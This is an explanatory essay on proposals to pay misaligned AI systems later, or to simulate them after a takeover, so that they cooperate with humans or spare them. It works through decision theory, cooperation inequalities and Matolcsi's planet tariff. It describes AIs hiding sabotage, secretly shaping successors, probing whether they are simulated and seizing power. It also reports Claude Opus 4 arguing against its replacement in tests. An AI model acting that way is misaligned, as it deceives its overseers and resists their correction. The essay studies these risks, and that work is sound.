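# Promising AI systems a reward from a future civilization, and simulating them to decide who earned it

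## The proposal and the ideas needed to understand it

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what its makers, and humanity more widely, want. Researchers worry most about takeover, in which an AI gains control of the world and humans cannot regain it. Most work on the problem tries to give AIs better goals or to keep dangerous ones under control. A smaller group of writers, publishing mostly on blogs and forums, assume that both efforts might fail and ask whether humans could still give a misaligned AI a reason to treat them well. They suggest that humanity promise now that, if it is still in charge of its own future after advanced AI arrives, it will spend some of its later wealth on rewarding the AI systems that behaved well towards humans. A civilization that had spread across many stars could pay far more than anyone alive today, using only a tiny share of its wealth.

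A misaligned AI that a company has put to work can cooperate, which means doing its work honestly and leaving humans in control. Or it can attempt a takeover, perhaps by helping a later and stronger AI carry one out. Ordinary incentives depend on someone who will still have the power to reward or punish afterwards, such as an employer who pays wages or a court that can send a thief to prison. Humans can switch off or retrain the AI if its takeover attempt fails, but if the attempt succeeds, nobody on Earth will be able to reward or punish it.

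### Two kinds of promise

Deferred reward is a promise to pay an AI later for what it does in the real world now. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes paying after "the singularity", meaning once humans have solved alignment and grown rich enough that they can easily check an old AI's conduct and pay for it. The payment is delayed because an AI that is good at hiding sabotage may fool the people who supervise it today, while later investigators with far better tools could work out what it did. *Making deals with early schemers*, a June 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how the payment might work. A donation would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests, and most of the money would stay in escrow until someone can judge whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

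This kind of promise suits an AI that would probably fail if it tried to take over. Redwood Research is considering systems that have no more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor that shares their aims. Such an AI must expect its makers to replace it soon with a more capable model. It gives up little by accepting the offer, and humans may well still be in charge when the reward is due.

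A simulation offer is meant to give an AI that has taken over a reason to spare humans. In worlds where humans keep control, their descendants build simulations of societies like ours on the verge of an AI takeover, let an AI inside each one seize power, and watch how it treats the simulated people. The AIs that spare them are rewarded in base reality, the world that is not simulated. In the version David Matolcsi published in 2024, an AI that spares one planet receives ten. An AI that takes over our own world can't tell by observation whether it is in one of these simulations, because a good enough simulation would look the same from inside. It therefore has to consider that sparing people might earn it the reward.

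*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* connects deferred rewards with simulations in one place. It suggests that humans could later simulate an AI many times at the moment when it chose whether to defect, and tell it beforehand that they would. The AI would then think it less likely that its own choice decides who controls the real world. Otherwise, whether one proposal works does not depend on the other. A deferred reward works only if the AI trusts people it can observe, and requires no view about simulations, while a simulation offer depends on the AI's guesses about a civilization it may never see.

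### Where the ideas came from

The simulation offer goes back at least to 2007, when Rolf Nelson proposed on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, that humans might deter a rogue AI by promising to recreate it later in a simulation and judge it there. That December, in the blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson noted that the philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar approach in 2004, with a human villain in place of the AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom touched on the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) under the name "anthropic capture". In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued against the hope that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would have game-theoretic reasons to leave humans a share of the universe. Matolcsi replied in September 2024 with a scheme that specified which conduct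 would earn a reward and how large it would be.

Bostrom's 2024 draft, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argued that powerful beings elsewhere may already share norms that a new superintelligence would have reason to respect. In 2025 Redwood Research considered deals with weaker systems. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* followed, which made much the same case but examined more closely what different AIs might want. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026) argues for training AIs to dislike gambles, so that small payments that humans can credibly promise would be enough to secure their cooperation. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, also from 2026, reports experiments on how several language models respond to the idea of a cosmic host.

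### Expected utility

Nearly all of these writers treat the AI as an agent that weighs outcomes by how much it wants them and how likely they are. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that action, and add up the results:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

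The agent then picks the action with the highest total.

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives a small numerical example in which humans offer an AI half of all future resources if it refrains from takeover. There might be a 50% chance that humans would keep the promise, and the AI might halve that figure because it cannot be sure that the evidence it sees is genuine. Suppose that the AI's utility is linear in resources, so that twice as much is worth twice as much to it, and that control of everything is worth 1 and control of nothing is worth 0. The offer is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If failure leaves the AI with nothing, a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.10 × 1 = 0.10, so the AI narrowly prefers the offer. With a 15% chance of success, the attempt would be worth 0.15 and the AI would refuse.

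The answer is quite different for a resource-satiable goal, which a small share of resources satisfies almost fully. In an example from the same notes, an AI might want only that its original data centre keep running undisturbed and logging high rewards. One millionth of all resources would be ample for that. With the same two doubts about the promise, an offer of that share is worth about 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 to this AI, so only a takeover attempt with a better than one in four chance of success would tempt it. Humans could therefore offer this AI far less than the first one and still give it a stronger reason not to attempt a takeover.

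### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

People disagree about what the words "given the action" mean in the formula. In most situations the disagreement makes no difference, but it matters a great deal in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969.

Two boxes stand on a table. The small one is open and holds $1,000. The large one is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the large box alone, or take both. Before you came in, a predictor who is right 99% of the time guessed what you would do. If the predictor expected you to take only the large box, the million is inside; otherwise, the large box is empty. The predictor has left and can no longer change what is in the boxes.

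Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. If p is the probability that the closed box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a causal reasoner takes both.

Under evidential decision theory, you choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. If you take only the large box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw it and put the $1,000,000 inside, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, the large box is probably empty, and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential reasoner therefore takes one box, and with these prizes would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of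 the time.

Under updateless decision theory, you follow the policy that looked best before you learned your own situation. Here that leads to the same choice as evidential decision theory, because a person who could choose a policy before the predictor's visit would choose to take one box. The theories lead to different choices in a variant where the large box is transparent, the predictor fills it only if it expects you to take it alone *even after seeing the million inside*, and you walk in and see the million.

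A causal reasoner takes both boxes, as before, and now an evidential reasoner does too. The evidential reasoner can already see the money, so its choice gives no further evidence about the contents, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The updateless reasoner still compares policies from the earlier standpoint. A policy of taking only the large box when it is full, and the $1,000 when it is not, is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A policy of always taking both is worth $11,000. So the updateless reasoner leaves $1,000 behind when the large box is full, which looks foolish at that moment. But the evidential reasoner seldom sees a full box, because the predictor foresees that it will take both and leaves the large box empty 99 times in 100.

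Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares developed a closely related theory, functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including inside the predictor's model of the agent, and should take only the large box in both stories. Philosophers disagree about which of these theories is right. The transparent version is relevant to the proposals about AI because an AI that knows it has taken over is in something like the position of the person who can already see the million.

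### Acausal trade

In Newcomb's problem, one party predicts and the other chooses. Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. It is called acausal because neither party's act affects the other.

Suppose that Ann and Ben live on planets too far apart for any signal to pass. Ann wants forests to flourish everywhere, including places she will never visit, and Ben wants the same for whales. Ann could protect the whales on her planet by giving up 1 unit of utility, and Ben would value their protection at 3. Ben could likewise give up 1 unit to protect a forest on his planet, which Ann would value at 3. Without cooperation, neither does so, and both end with 0. If both do, each ends with 3 − 1 = 2. They cannot sign a contract, but they may each know enough about the other to work out how the other would reason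 in this situation. Ann can then protect the whales because she predicts that Ben will protect the forest only for someone who protects the whales, and Ben can reason likewise about Ann.

If Ben protects the forest anyway, Ann can neglect the whales and end up with 3 instead of 2. A causal reasoner would do that, since nothing she does can affect Ben's planet. The trade works only if Ben's prediction matches what Ann will actually do, so that if she would cheat, Ben will have predicted it and left the forest unprotected.

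That requirement is hard to meet. An AI of roughly human ability might hope to help some later, stronger AI take over and be rewarded afterwards. According to *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, the weaker AI would have to correlate its decision to help with the stronger AI's decision to reward it, and it plausibly knows nothing about which AI will win or how that AI will think. Bostrom suggests that very advanced civilizations, which are much better placed, may coordinate by modelling one another's choices and making their own depend on what they expect.

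### Self-locating uncertainty and weight

Self-locating uncertainty is not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. A person can have it even if she knows everything about how the world is laid out. For example, a guest who wakes in one of a hotel's ten identical rooms, with no view from the window, may know from the floor plan that exactly one room is on the ground floor, but not whether it is hers. If nothing favours one room over another, a natural answer is that she has a one-in-ten chance of being on the ground floor.

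In the AI version of the rooms example, one AI is in base reality and nine are simulated. All ten have the same memories and see the same things, so they have the same evidence. If they reason in the same way and count every situation equally, each gives a probability of one in ten to being the real one. Elga's 2004 villain faced a similar predicament. Nelson reported in *Adam Elga on deterrence* that Elga concluded a rational villain should give in, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with the result. Nelson doubted that Elga himself would give in. In an earlier post on the same blog, Nelson granted that neither he nor his readers would ever accept such reasoning in their own case, and asked only whether an AI might.

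Counting every situation equally is an assumption. The weight of a possible world or branch, also called its measure, is how much it counts in a calculation. The term matters most in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, where a quantum event with two possible results produces branches of reality for each result. Branches can differ in weight, and an agent might reasonably care less about what happens in a branch with very little weight.

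In an example from Bostrom, an observer's probability of living in a simulation depends heavily on whether all the branches are real. A fair quantum coin toss decides whether a civilization that runs a vast number of simulations comes into being. Suppose, for illustration, that it would simulate 1,000 copies of one observer, and that she does not treat her own existence as evidence for worlds with more people in them. If only one result of the toss is real, her probability of living in a simulation should be about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that nobody ever ran one. On the many-worlds view, both results are real, each with weight ½. The simulated copies then have a combined weight of 1,000 × ½ = 500, and the originals, one in each branch, have a combined weight of ½ + ½ = 1. Her probability of living in a simulation rises to 500 in 501, or about 99.8%. The expected number of simulated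 copies, weighted by measure, is 500 on either view, so, as Bostrom notes, someone who judges outcomes by impersonal totals may have no immediate reason to act differently.

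## Paying an AI later for what it does now

An AI might earn a deferred reward by admitting that its goals differ from those its developer intended, or by doing honest safety research when it could have sabotaged the work without being caught. The developer would keep a record of what the AI did and a copy of the AI, so that people could later judge its conduct and reward it.

*Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives two reasons why the rewards developers already give AIs during training can't replace a promise of payment in the distant future. Training can reinforce only behaviour that someone detects, and a clever AI might hide its sabotage until it was too late to respond. Rewarding an AI in training for saying that it was misaligned would also teach it to say so whether or not it was true. A promise of later payment appeals to goals the AI already has,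 and investigators can wait to judge the AI until they are able to check what it did.

There is also a moral argument for paying. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Carl Shulman suggest that society may owe misaligned AIs compensation for restricting them to protect the public. They think the case is especially strong once intense safety measures are no longer needed. Keeping copies of early AIs would let humans deal with the danger first and compensate the AIs afterwards.

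The moral argument is in tension with the practical one. If society owes an AI compensation for having restricted it, it owes that compensation however the AI behaved, and a guaranteed payment gives the AI no reason to behave well. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research raises a version of this problem in *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026), writing that it may be wrong to make an AI earn something it wants if providing it costs the developer almost nothing.

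### What must be true of the AI

The AI has to care about what happens after its deployment. Redwood Research concedes that delayed judgement doesn't work for an AI that strongly prefers to have its resources now. If the AI is only mildly impatient, it just needs a larger payment. In an example from Forethought, an AI that would cooperate for $394 today needs about $633 if payment is five years away and it discounts the future at 10% a year. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes offering short-sighted AIs something immediate, such as computing time in a secure environment. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden adds that AIs with mainly short-term goals are less likely to attempt a takeover, so humans lose less if a distant reward doesn't motivate those AIs.

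The payment must also advance the AI's goals, and humans must be willing to provide it. Redwood Research guesses that most plausible AI goals would be unrelated to human values rather than directly opposed to them, so the main obstacle would be cost. But some goals are bad enough to rule out any deal. Pan's example is an AI that wants to be a sadistic dictator over digital minds, including uploaded humans.

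The practical argument for paying an AI requires only that an offer change what the AI does. Pan told the news site Transformer that AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals". Whether the AI has any inner experience makes no difference to the people relying on the deal. It may seem naive to assume that an AI wants anything like wages, and *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* calls some of Bostrom and Shulman's points "too anthropomorphic", but the practical argument assumes much less than theirs does.

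A third condition is that someone can later work out which AI earned the reward, and can either run that AI again or serve its goals without it. This is why the proposals require keeping model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the AI behaves. If the developer deletes them, an AI that cares about its own future can't be run again to receive its reward, but one that cares about animal welfare could still be rewarded if somebody recorded what it wanted.

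Storing an AI's weights is not much of a reward in itself. One reader of Finnveden's notes suggested that humans promise never to switch any AI off for good, and another replied that an AI with a task to finish can't finish it while "preserved in a vault". Weights also show only what an AI was like, not what it did, so Redwood Research wants developers to keep important conversations and logs of the AI's actions too. Later investigators could then find out whether it sabotaged its work, held back useful ideas or attacked the company.

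A developer can run thousands of copies of an AI from one set of weights, so humans must also decide which copies to pay. Forethought points out that paying one copy is enough if each cares as much about payments to the others as about payments to itself. If each cares only about itself, humans must pay every copy. Doing so is harder when the reward is deferred, since most copies will have stopped running long before it is due. The promise therefore suits an AI that identifies with its weights, or wants something outside itself, much better than one that cares only about the copy now running.

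Finally, the AI must think payment likely. It may doubt that a later generation would honour the promise. It may also doubt that anyone has made the promise, because developers control nearly everything it reads and can train it on forged documents. Pan reports that such training plants plausible false beliefs reasonably well, and apparently works no worse in larger models.

Finnveden is somewhat reassured that developers who could fool an AI completely would have little to fear from it. A dangerous AI probably understands the world well enough to recognise a real offer. Pan argues more specifically that an AI that does AI research for its developer has to know a good deal about how to deceive AIs, and so can judge whether faking an offer would take more resources than honouring it. She admits that her argument isn't foolproof, since developers could also falsify the AI's experiments. She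 thinks current AIs have no channel of information that is secure against their makers, and suggests halting some research on planting false beliefs so that future AIs might have one.

### Why a causal reasoner can accept

An AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory to accept this arrangement, because its actions affect whether it gets paid. Its conduct goes into a record, which affects what later investigators conclude, and their conclusion determines the payment. An agent that follows causal decision theory, and so takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, can therefore accept for the same reason it would accept a job.

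The AI's other possible partner is a later misaligned AI that takes power and rewards those who helped it. Humans have an advantage over this future AI because they already exist and have an ordinary causal reason to promise a reward, since an AI that reads the promise may cooperate. The future AI can't promise anything yet, and by the time it holds power it will already have received the help. Redwood Research compares the weaker AI, with some hesitation, to a person in a besieged city who considers betraying it in the hope that the besiegers will reward them. Such traitors have a mixed record of getting their reward.

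### The cooperation inequality

Take an AI that could attempt a takeover by itself. Let p be its chance of success, and suppose that success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. If it cooperates, it has a chance q of receiving a reward worth u. It cooperates if

q × u > p

Suppose p is 0.2. A resource-satiable AI might value its reward at u = 0.9, almost as much as controlling everything. It cooperates if q is above 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, so it can accept even if it thinks the promise will probably fail. If humans instead offer a millionth of all resources to an AI that values them linearly, u is 0.000001. This AI never accepts, because even a certain payment is worth far less to it than 0.2. The table gives the lowest chance of payment at which each AI would cooperate.

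| Chance that takeover succeeds | Resource-satiable AI, u = 0.9 | Linear AI offered a tenth of all resources | Linear AI offered a millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 10% | never |
| 20% | 22% | never | never |
| 50% | 56% | never | never |
| 80% | 89% | never | never |
| 95% | never | never | never |

The probability q is the product of three others: that humans are still in charge when the payment falls due, that investigators judge the AI correctly, and that people then actually pay. If the AI puts these at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.5, q is about 0.32 and the resource-satiable AI with a 20% chance of takeover cooperates. If it thinks humans have only a 0.4 chance of staying in charge, q drops to 0.18 and it rebels. So protection against *other* AIs makes the promise more attractive to this one, as long as it can see the protection.

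Even without a promise, q would be above zero. Finnveden expects that in most futures where humans keep control, at least one person in a thousand would want to use at least a thousandth of their resources to repay the early AIs that had helped. That comes to a millionth of all resources, which is enough to satisfy some AIs. He guesses that a strong promise might raise such an AI's chance of payment by about ten percentage points. Much of that gain would come from the developer committing to save the AI's weights and release the information others would need to pay it.

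An AI's goals may also be mixed. Finnveden imagines an AI that gets half of its possible utility from something that takes few resources to provide, and the other half in proportion to the resources it gets. If it expects humans to provide the first half anyway, it rebels only when its chance of success is above 50%. Each further 1% of resources it expects to receive raises that threshold by half a percentage point. Such an offer deters rebellion in fewer cases than it would if all of the AI's utility were proportional to resources, but the attempts it prevents had about an even chance of succeeding.

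### AIs that cannot take over alone

Most of the proposals have a weaker AI in mind, one that can only make a takeover by some later AI a little more likely. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* gives a separate inequality for this case. Let h be the chance that humans stay in control even if the weaker AI works against them, and d the amount that its cooperation would add to that chance. Let C be the value it expects from the reward if humans do stay in control, and T the value to it of a takeover by the later AI. Cooperation is worth (h + d) × C + (1 − h − d) × T. Sabotage earns no reward and is worth (1 − h) × T. Subtracting one from the other shows that the AI cooperates if

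h × C > d × (T − C)

Suppose h is 0.6 and d is 0.02. A resource-satiable AI that gives the promise a 50% chance has C = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Even if the later AI shares all its goals (T = 1), the left side is 0.27 and the right side is only 0.011, so it cooperates.

A linear AI can now accept too, though it would hardly ever do so if it could take over by itself. If it is offered 1% of all resources, again with an even chance of payment, C is 0.005. If the later AI shares its goals, the left side is 0.003 and the right side is about 0.02, so the weaker AI refuses. But the later AI may have quite different goals. If we take T to be the chance that the later AI would serve the weaker AI's goals, the weaker AI cooperates whenever it puts that chance below about 15%.

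Finnveden considers such differences between AIs a strong and straightforward reason to think that payment could reduce the risk of takeover. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests deliberately making them larger by varying the training data or the design from one generation to the next. Developers would still try to give every generation good goals, and the variation would matter only if they failed. The weaker AI could try to secretly shape its successor's goals. Redwood Research doubts that this would often work, since the AI would have to secretly solve a problem that its own developers had failed to solve even without needing to hide their work.

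The AI's decision theory affects d, the difference it expects sabotage to make. A causal reasoner counts only the effect of its own sabotage, which is usually small. An evidential reasoner might treat its choice as evidence of what many similar AIs will do, and so count the effect of all their sabotage. A larger d makes cooperation less attractive whenever the AI values a takeover more than the reward, so in this respect humans are better off facing a causal reasoner.

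### When takeover is nearly certain

The promise stops working as p approaches 1. Because neither q nor u can be greater than 1, the promise can sway an AI that is 95% sure of success only if the AI is nearly certain the reward will arrive and values it almost as highly as controlling everything. Offering more resources does little for a resource-satiable AI, which was nearly satisfied already. It may even do harm, because implausibly high offers are harder to believe, as Redwood Research warns.

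The risk-averse AIs that Forethought wants developers to train face the same limit, since payment must be more likely than a successful takeover. In its main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. If this AI has a 50% chance of takeover and a 51% chance of payment, an offer of about $394 is enough to persuade it not to try. A risk-neutral AI would want most of the universe. If the chance of payment were 49%, no sum would persuade either AI.

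Forethought replies that less confident AIs will probably come first and could help to align later ones. The same AI might also be persuadable earlier in its training, when any apparent opportunity to rebel could be a test. This assumes there is enough time before AIs become more confident. Pan warns that if progress is very fast, an AI that was too well controlled for anyone to need a deal with it might soon be so powerful that people could not offer it enough to accept one. The inequality does not address that objection, which depends on how quickly p rises.

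### How the proposals would settle the payment

Fixing the sum in advance is difficult because nobody yet knows how much an AI's help will be worth. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes promising an amount that is very large by today's standards and, if at all possible, enough to make cooperation comfortably worthwhile. The exact figure would be decided later. Redwood Research suggests that a future superintelligent AI could settle the terms with the help of a "truth commission".

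Finnveden prefers to negotiate where possible, and would add a "no regret" rule for AIs that help without an agreement. If an AI acts because it reasonably believes that its action will help, the developer should repay it generously enough that it doesn't regret the action. He admits that the rule has the ugly consequence of rewarding ruthlessness, since an AI that would happily destroy humanity needs a larger payment to avoid regret than one with scruples about hurting people.

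Negotiation is itself risky for the AI, because it may have to reveal that it is misaligned, and by default it forgets the conversation while the humans remember. Pan proposes telling every AI, including an aligned one, to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that negotiating doesn't reveal misalignment unless the AI accepts a deal. She would also prioritize payments that the AI can verify soon and that nobody can take back, so that it doesn't have to rely on a distant promise. But humans may not know for decades whether an AI's alignment research was honest, and if they pay before then, they may be rewarding sabotage.

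Finnveden roughly estimated how much a very ambitious promise, in which a leading AI company sets aside 10% of its equity for AIs, might reduce the risk of AI takeover. He starts with a world where AIs often develop unintended goals and hide them. He assumes that the promise raises the chance that any one AI cooperates by 15 percentage points, and halves this because others might have cooperated anyway. He also assumes that cooperation lowers the risk of takeover by 17 points. He then multiplies by 20% for the chance of being in such a world, and by 55% because humans might discover the hidden goals without help. This gives a reduction of about 0.14 percentage points. Finnveden says not to take the numbers at face value, and most of them are guesses about AIs that did not exist when he wrote.

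### What Anthropic has promised

In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*. Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model it retires about the model's development and use, record any preferences the model has about future models, and keep the transcripts with Anthropic's own analysis. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.

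Anthropic gave safety as one of its reasons for the commitments. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued against being taken offline and replaced, and had resorted to misaligned behaviour when it had no other option. But the commitments include no payment and do not depend on how a model behaved. Anthropic does not promise to run the stored models again or to act on the preferences it records. It is only "exploring" ways for past models to pursue their interests.

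This commitment meets half of one of the conditions for a deferred reward. Anthropic could restore a model that had earned something, as long as the company survived until then. But it has not promised to keep the logs of a model's work that investigators would need to decide whether the model had earned anything, and the commitment doesn't cover versions that Anthropic never released or used much internally. The interviews could still help, because a later generation that wanted to reward a model would have some record of what the model said it wanted.

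Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to developers on request. When Opus 3 asked in its interview for a way to keep sharing its reflections, Anthropic offered it a blog, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays and can veto them, but do not edit them. This gives later AIs some evidence that a developer will act on a model's request when doing so takes little money or effort. But Anthropic chose Opus 3 because researchers found it interesting and many users loved it, not as a reward for cooperation, and it has not committed to doing the same for every future model.

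## The simulation offer, step by step

A deferred reward can do little to sway an AI that has already taken over. Nelson's 2007 message to the SL4 mailing list was an early attempt to find something that could. He asked readers to imagine that only two things could happen in 2040. Either a friendly AI arrives and all is well, or a rogue AI escapes. The rogue AI's only goal is to work out some calculation, C, to 400 decimal places. It has read the whole internet, invented self-replicating machines, and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware, which would kill everyone as a side effect.

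Nelson responded with a public promise, made before either AI existed. If the friendly AI came, he would ask it in about 2050 to copy the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, giving the copy the same goals, beliefs and observations. He would run the copy until it believed it was about to decide humanity's fate. If it went ahead, he would switch it off before it finished calculating C. If it relented, rewrote itself to be friendly and found a harmless way to calculate C, he would let it finish. A real rogue AI in 2040 would have read the promise and would not know whether it was the original or the copy.

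In a second version of the promise, Nelson would ask the friendly AI which of the promises he could have made in 2007 would have worked best, and then act as if he had made it. This version did not rely on his own ability to choose good terms. He did not expect much of either version. In *Things that could go wrong*, a blog post from December 2007, he wrote that "we'd have to be pretty lucky to pull it off", though it might be worth trying with so much at stake.

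The reward in Nelson's example is the chance to finish C, a calculation that is as good inside a simulation as outside one. Few goals can be met equally well in a simulation. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, may not care about simulated ones. In *Things that could go wrong*, Nelson lists the difficulty of an AI whose goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. A promise to let such an AI finish its work in the simulation would give it no reason to change its behavior. Matolcsi's later scheme avoids this problem because the simulators give the reward in base reality.

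### What the AI has to do

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) has the simulations run by a future civilization that has built a superintelligence sharing its goals and has spread across much of the universe. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over and has not yet had time to build much more powerful successors. If computer simulations could not fool it, Matolcsi would instead use physical planets with real biological life, fake stars and tiny robots to keep watch.

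Once the AI is in charge, the simulators look for what he calls the approved behaviour. The AI must stabilize the situation and make sure nobody builds another dangerous AI, without otherwise harming the humans. It must then change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. After that, it may interfere only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out with some new technology.

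The AI has to make this change before it becomes much smarter or better informed, because a more capable AI might be able to tell whether it is in a simulation. An AI that already knew it was in base reality could expect no reward and would have no reason to spare anyone. So the simulators treat an attempt to find out as a refusal. Under Matolcsi's rules, before making the change, the AI must not build successors that could detect the simulation, start colonizing space on a large scale, or run computations that it expects would take the simulators a great deal of computing power to simulate.

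After binding itself, the AI can do as it likes with the rest of the universe. An AI in base reality will grow more confident as it spreads that it is not in a simulation, since nobody is likely to simulate such a large world. But by then, its own code will prevent it from acting against the people on Earth.

To change its own goals reliably and permanently, a young AI must more or less solve the alignment problem, which its makers have just failed to do, without first becoming much more intelligent. Matolcsi accepts that this may be hard and would let the AI take as long as it needs. He adds that the AI would be wise to solve the problem anyway before building smarter successors. That is a good reason for it to try, but an AI that can outmanoeuvre its makers may still not be able to solve alignment.

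Finally, the simulators use their own superintelligent AIs to inspect the result. If they are satisfied that neither the AI nor its successors will ever harm the humans, they reveal themselves and give the AI ten real planets, which it can use freely as long as it does not torture sentient beings there. If the AI harmed the humans or began testing whether it was in a simulation, they stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

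### The tariff

Matolcsi lists the rewards he would personally give if he lived to run such simulations. An upload here is a person whose brain the AI has scanned and now runs as software.

| What the AI does in the simulation | Payment in base reality |
|---|---|
| Leaves the humans alone and free | 10 planets |
| Does so after killing some of them in the takeover | 10 planets, less a deduction in proportion to the deaths |
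| Leaves only some human population, permanently alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone physically but keeps them running as uploads | 2 planets, if the uploads have experiences like those of the originals |
| Leaves the humans alone and also makes approved improvements to Earth | 20 planets |
| Refuses, or tests whether it is in a simulation | At best a server to run on |

Matolcsi offers only a small reward for uploads because he wants the deal to keep his friends and their children from dying. He is willing to give up planets for that, even though a strict utilitarian, who adds up all the good in every world, would keep them. An improvement earns the extra ten planets only if the future Matolcsi approves of it and the people then living on Earth don't really object. He says he would judge conservatively, by what people in 2024 would have accepted. One of his examples is ending animal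 suffering in a way that doesn't bother the humans.

Soares had objected to such bargains because nobody knows how to specify what humans really want, so even a willing AI might deliver something terrible. Matolcsi replies that the AI only has to predict what will earn a reward, as it did in training when it learned which answers people would approve of. He admits that predicting simulators it has never met is harder. His reply is convincing for the basic request to leave people alone, which is fairly simple. It is weaker for the improvements, where an AI could easily misjudge what people would accept, but an unsure AI could skip them and still earn ten planets.

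The AI needs only to think that any simulators are probably people with concerns like Matolcsi's, even if he isn't one of them. He wrote the post mainly to give a future AI some evidence of this. If people in a civilization like ours made such plans while still unsure of surviving, people in one that did survive probably made them too.

### AIs that want only to survive

Some AIs might want only to survive and protect their reward signal, or to complete one difficult but limited task. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask more of them. He would have such an AI build a successor that shares human goals but also protects the original AI and leaves it room for its task, and then hand over power. In return, the simulators guarantee its survival or the completion of its task. If it spares the humans but keeps power, they flip a coin to decide whether it survives. If it refuses to cooperate and harms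 people unnecessarily, its chance of survival is at most 25%. Matolcsi keeps that chance above zero so that the AI is still better off for having existed, partly because he does not want the offer to count as a threat.

Take an AI that cares only about survival and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a simulation. In base reality it has already won, so suppose that it is certain to survive there if it keeps power, and 99% likely to survive if it trusts a successor to protect it. The three policies give it these chances:

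- Refusing: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 92.5%
- Sparing the humans but keeping power: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%
- Handing over power: 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 1 = 99.1%

With these numbers, handing over is the best policy whenever the AI puts its chance of being in a simulation above about 2%. This low threshold depends on the AI having no use for the rest of the universe and on its trust in the successor.

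Such an AI has another option, which Nelson had already listed in *Things that could go wrong*. It could keep the universe, run a great many simulations of its own early life and let every copy survive. An AI that expected to do this might think it was probably in one of its own simulations, where it could refuse safely. Matolcsi says he doesn't know whether it would prefer this to handing over power. In the comments under his post, he agreed that the larger bargain would probably fail, because other civilizations could also simulate such AIs and make demands of their own. He still expects sparing the humans to be worthwhile, since this kind of AI would give up so little by doing it.

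Rewarding only AIs that had seized power would give AIs a reason to seize it, so Matolcsi adds a rule for any highly capable AI that chooses not to scheme and lets its developers train it to share human goals. The simulators save a copy of the AI from before the training changed its values, revive that copy outside the simulation, and reward it at least as much as an AI that took over and then gave up power.

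### When ten planets are enough

Matolcsi's clearest case is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, so that ten planets are worth ten times as much to it as one. Let s be the probability it gives to being in one of these simulations. If it is in one, sparing the humans earns it 10 real planets and costs it nothing real. If it is in base reality, sparing them costs it the use of one planet. It does better to spare them if

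10 × s > 1 × (1 − s)

which is true whenever s is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The AI may also doubt that the simulators will pay. If k is the chance that they do, the left side becomes 10 × k × s, and the AI spares the humans when s is above 1 / (1 + 10k). This threshold is about 17% for k = 0.5 and 50% for k = 0.1. An AI that sees a 1% chance of payment has to be 91% sure it is in a simulation to spare them.

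The successful civilization can raise s by running more simulations. Suppose a fraction P of civilizations like ours keep control of their AIs and each run N simulations, while AIs take over the rest. If an AI counts each such situation equally, the odds that it is in a simulation are P × N to 1 − P. When one civilization in ten succeeds and runs 1,000 simulations, the odds are 100 to 0.9 and s is above 99%.

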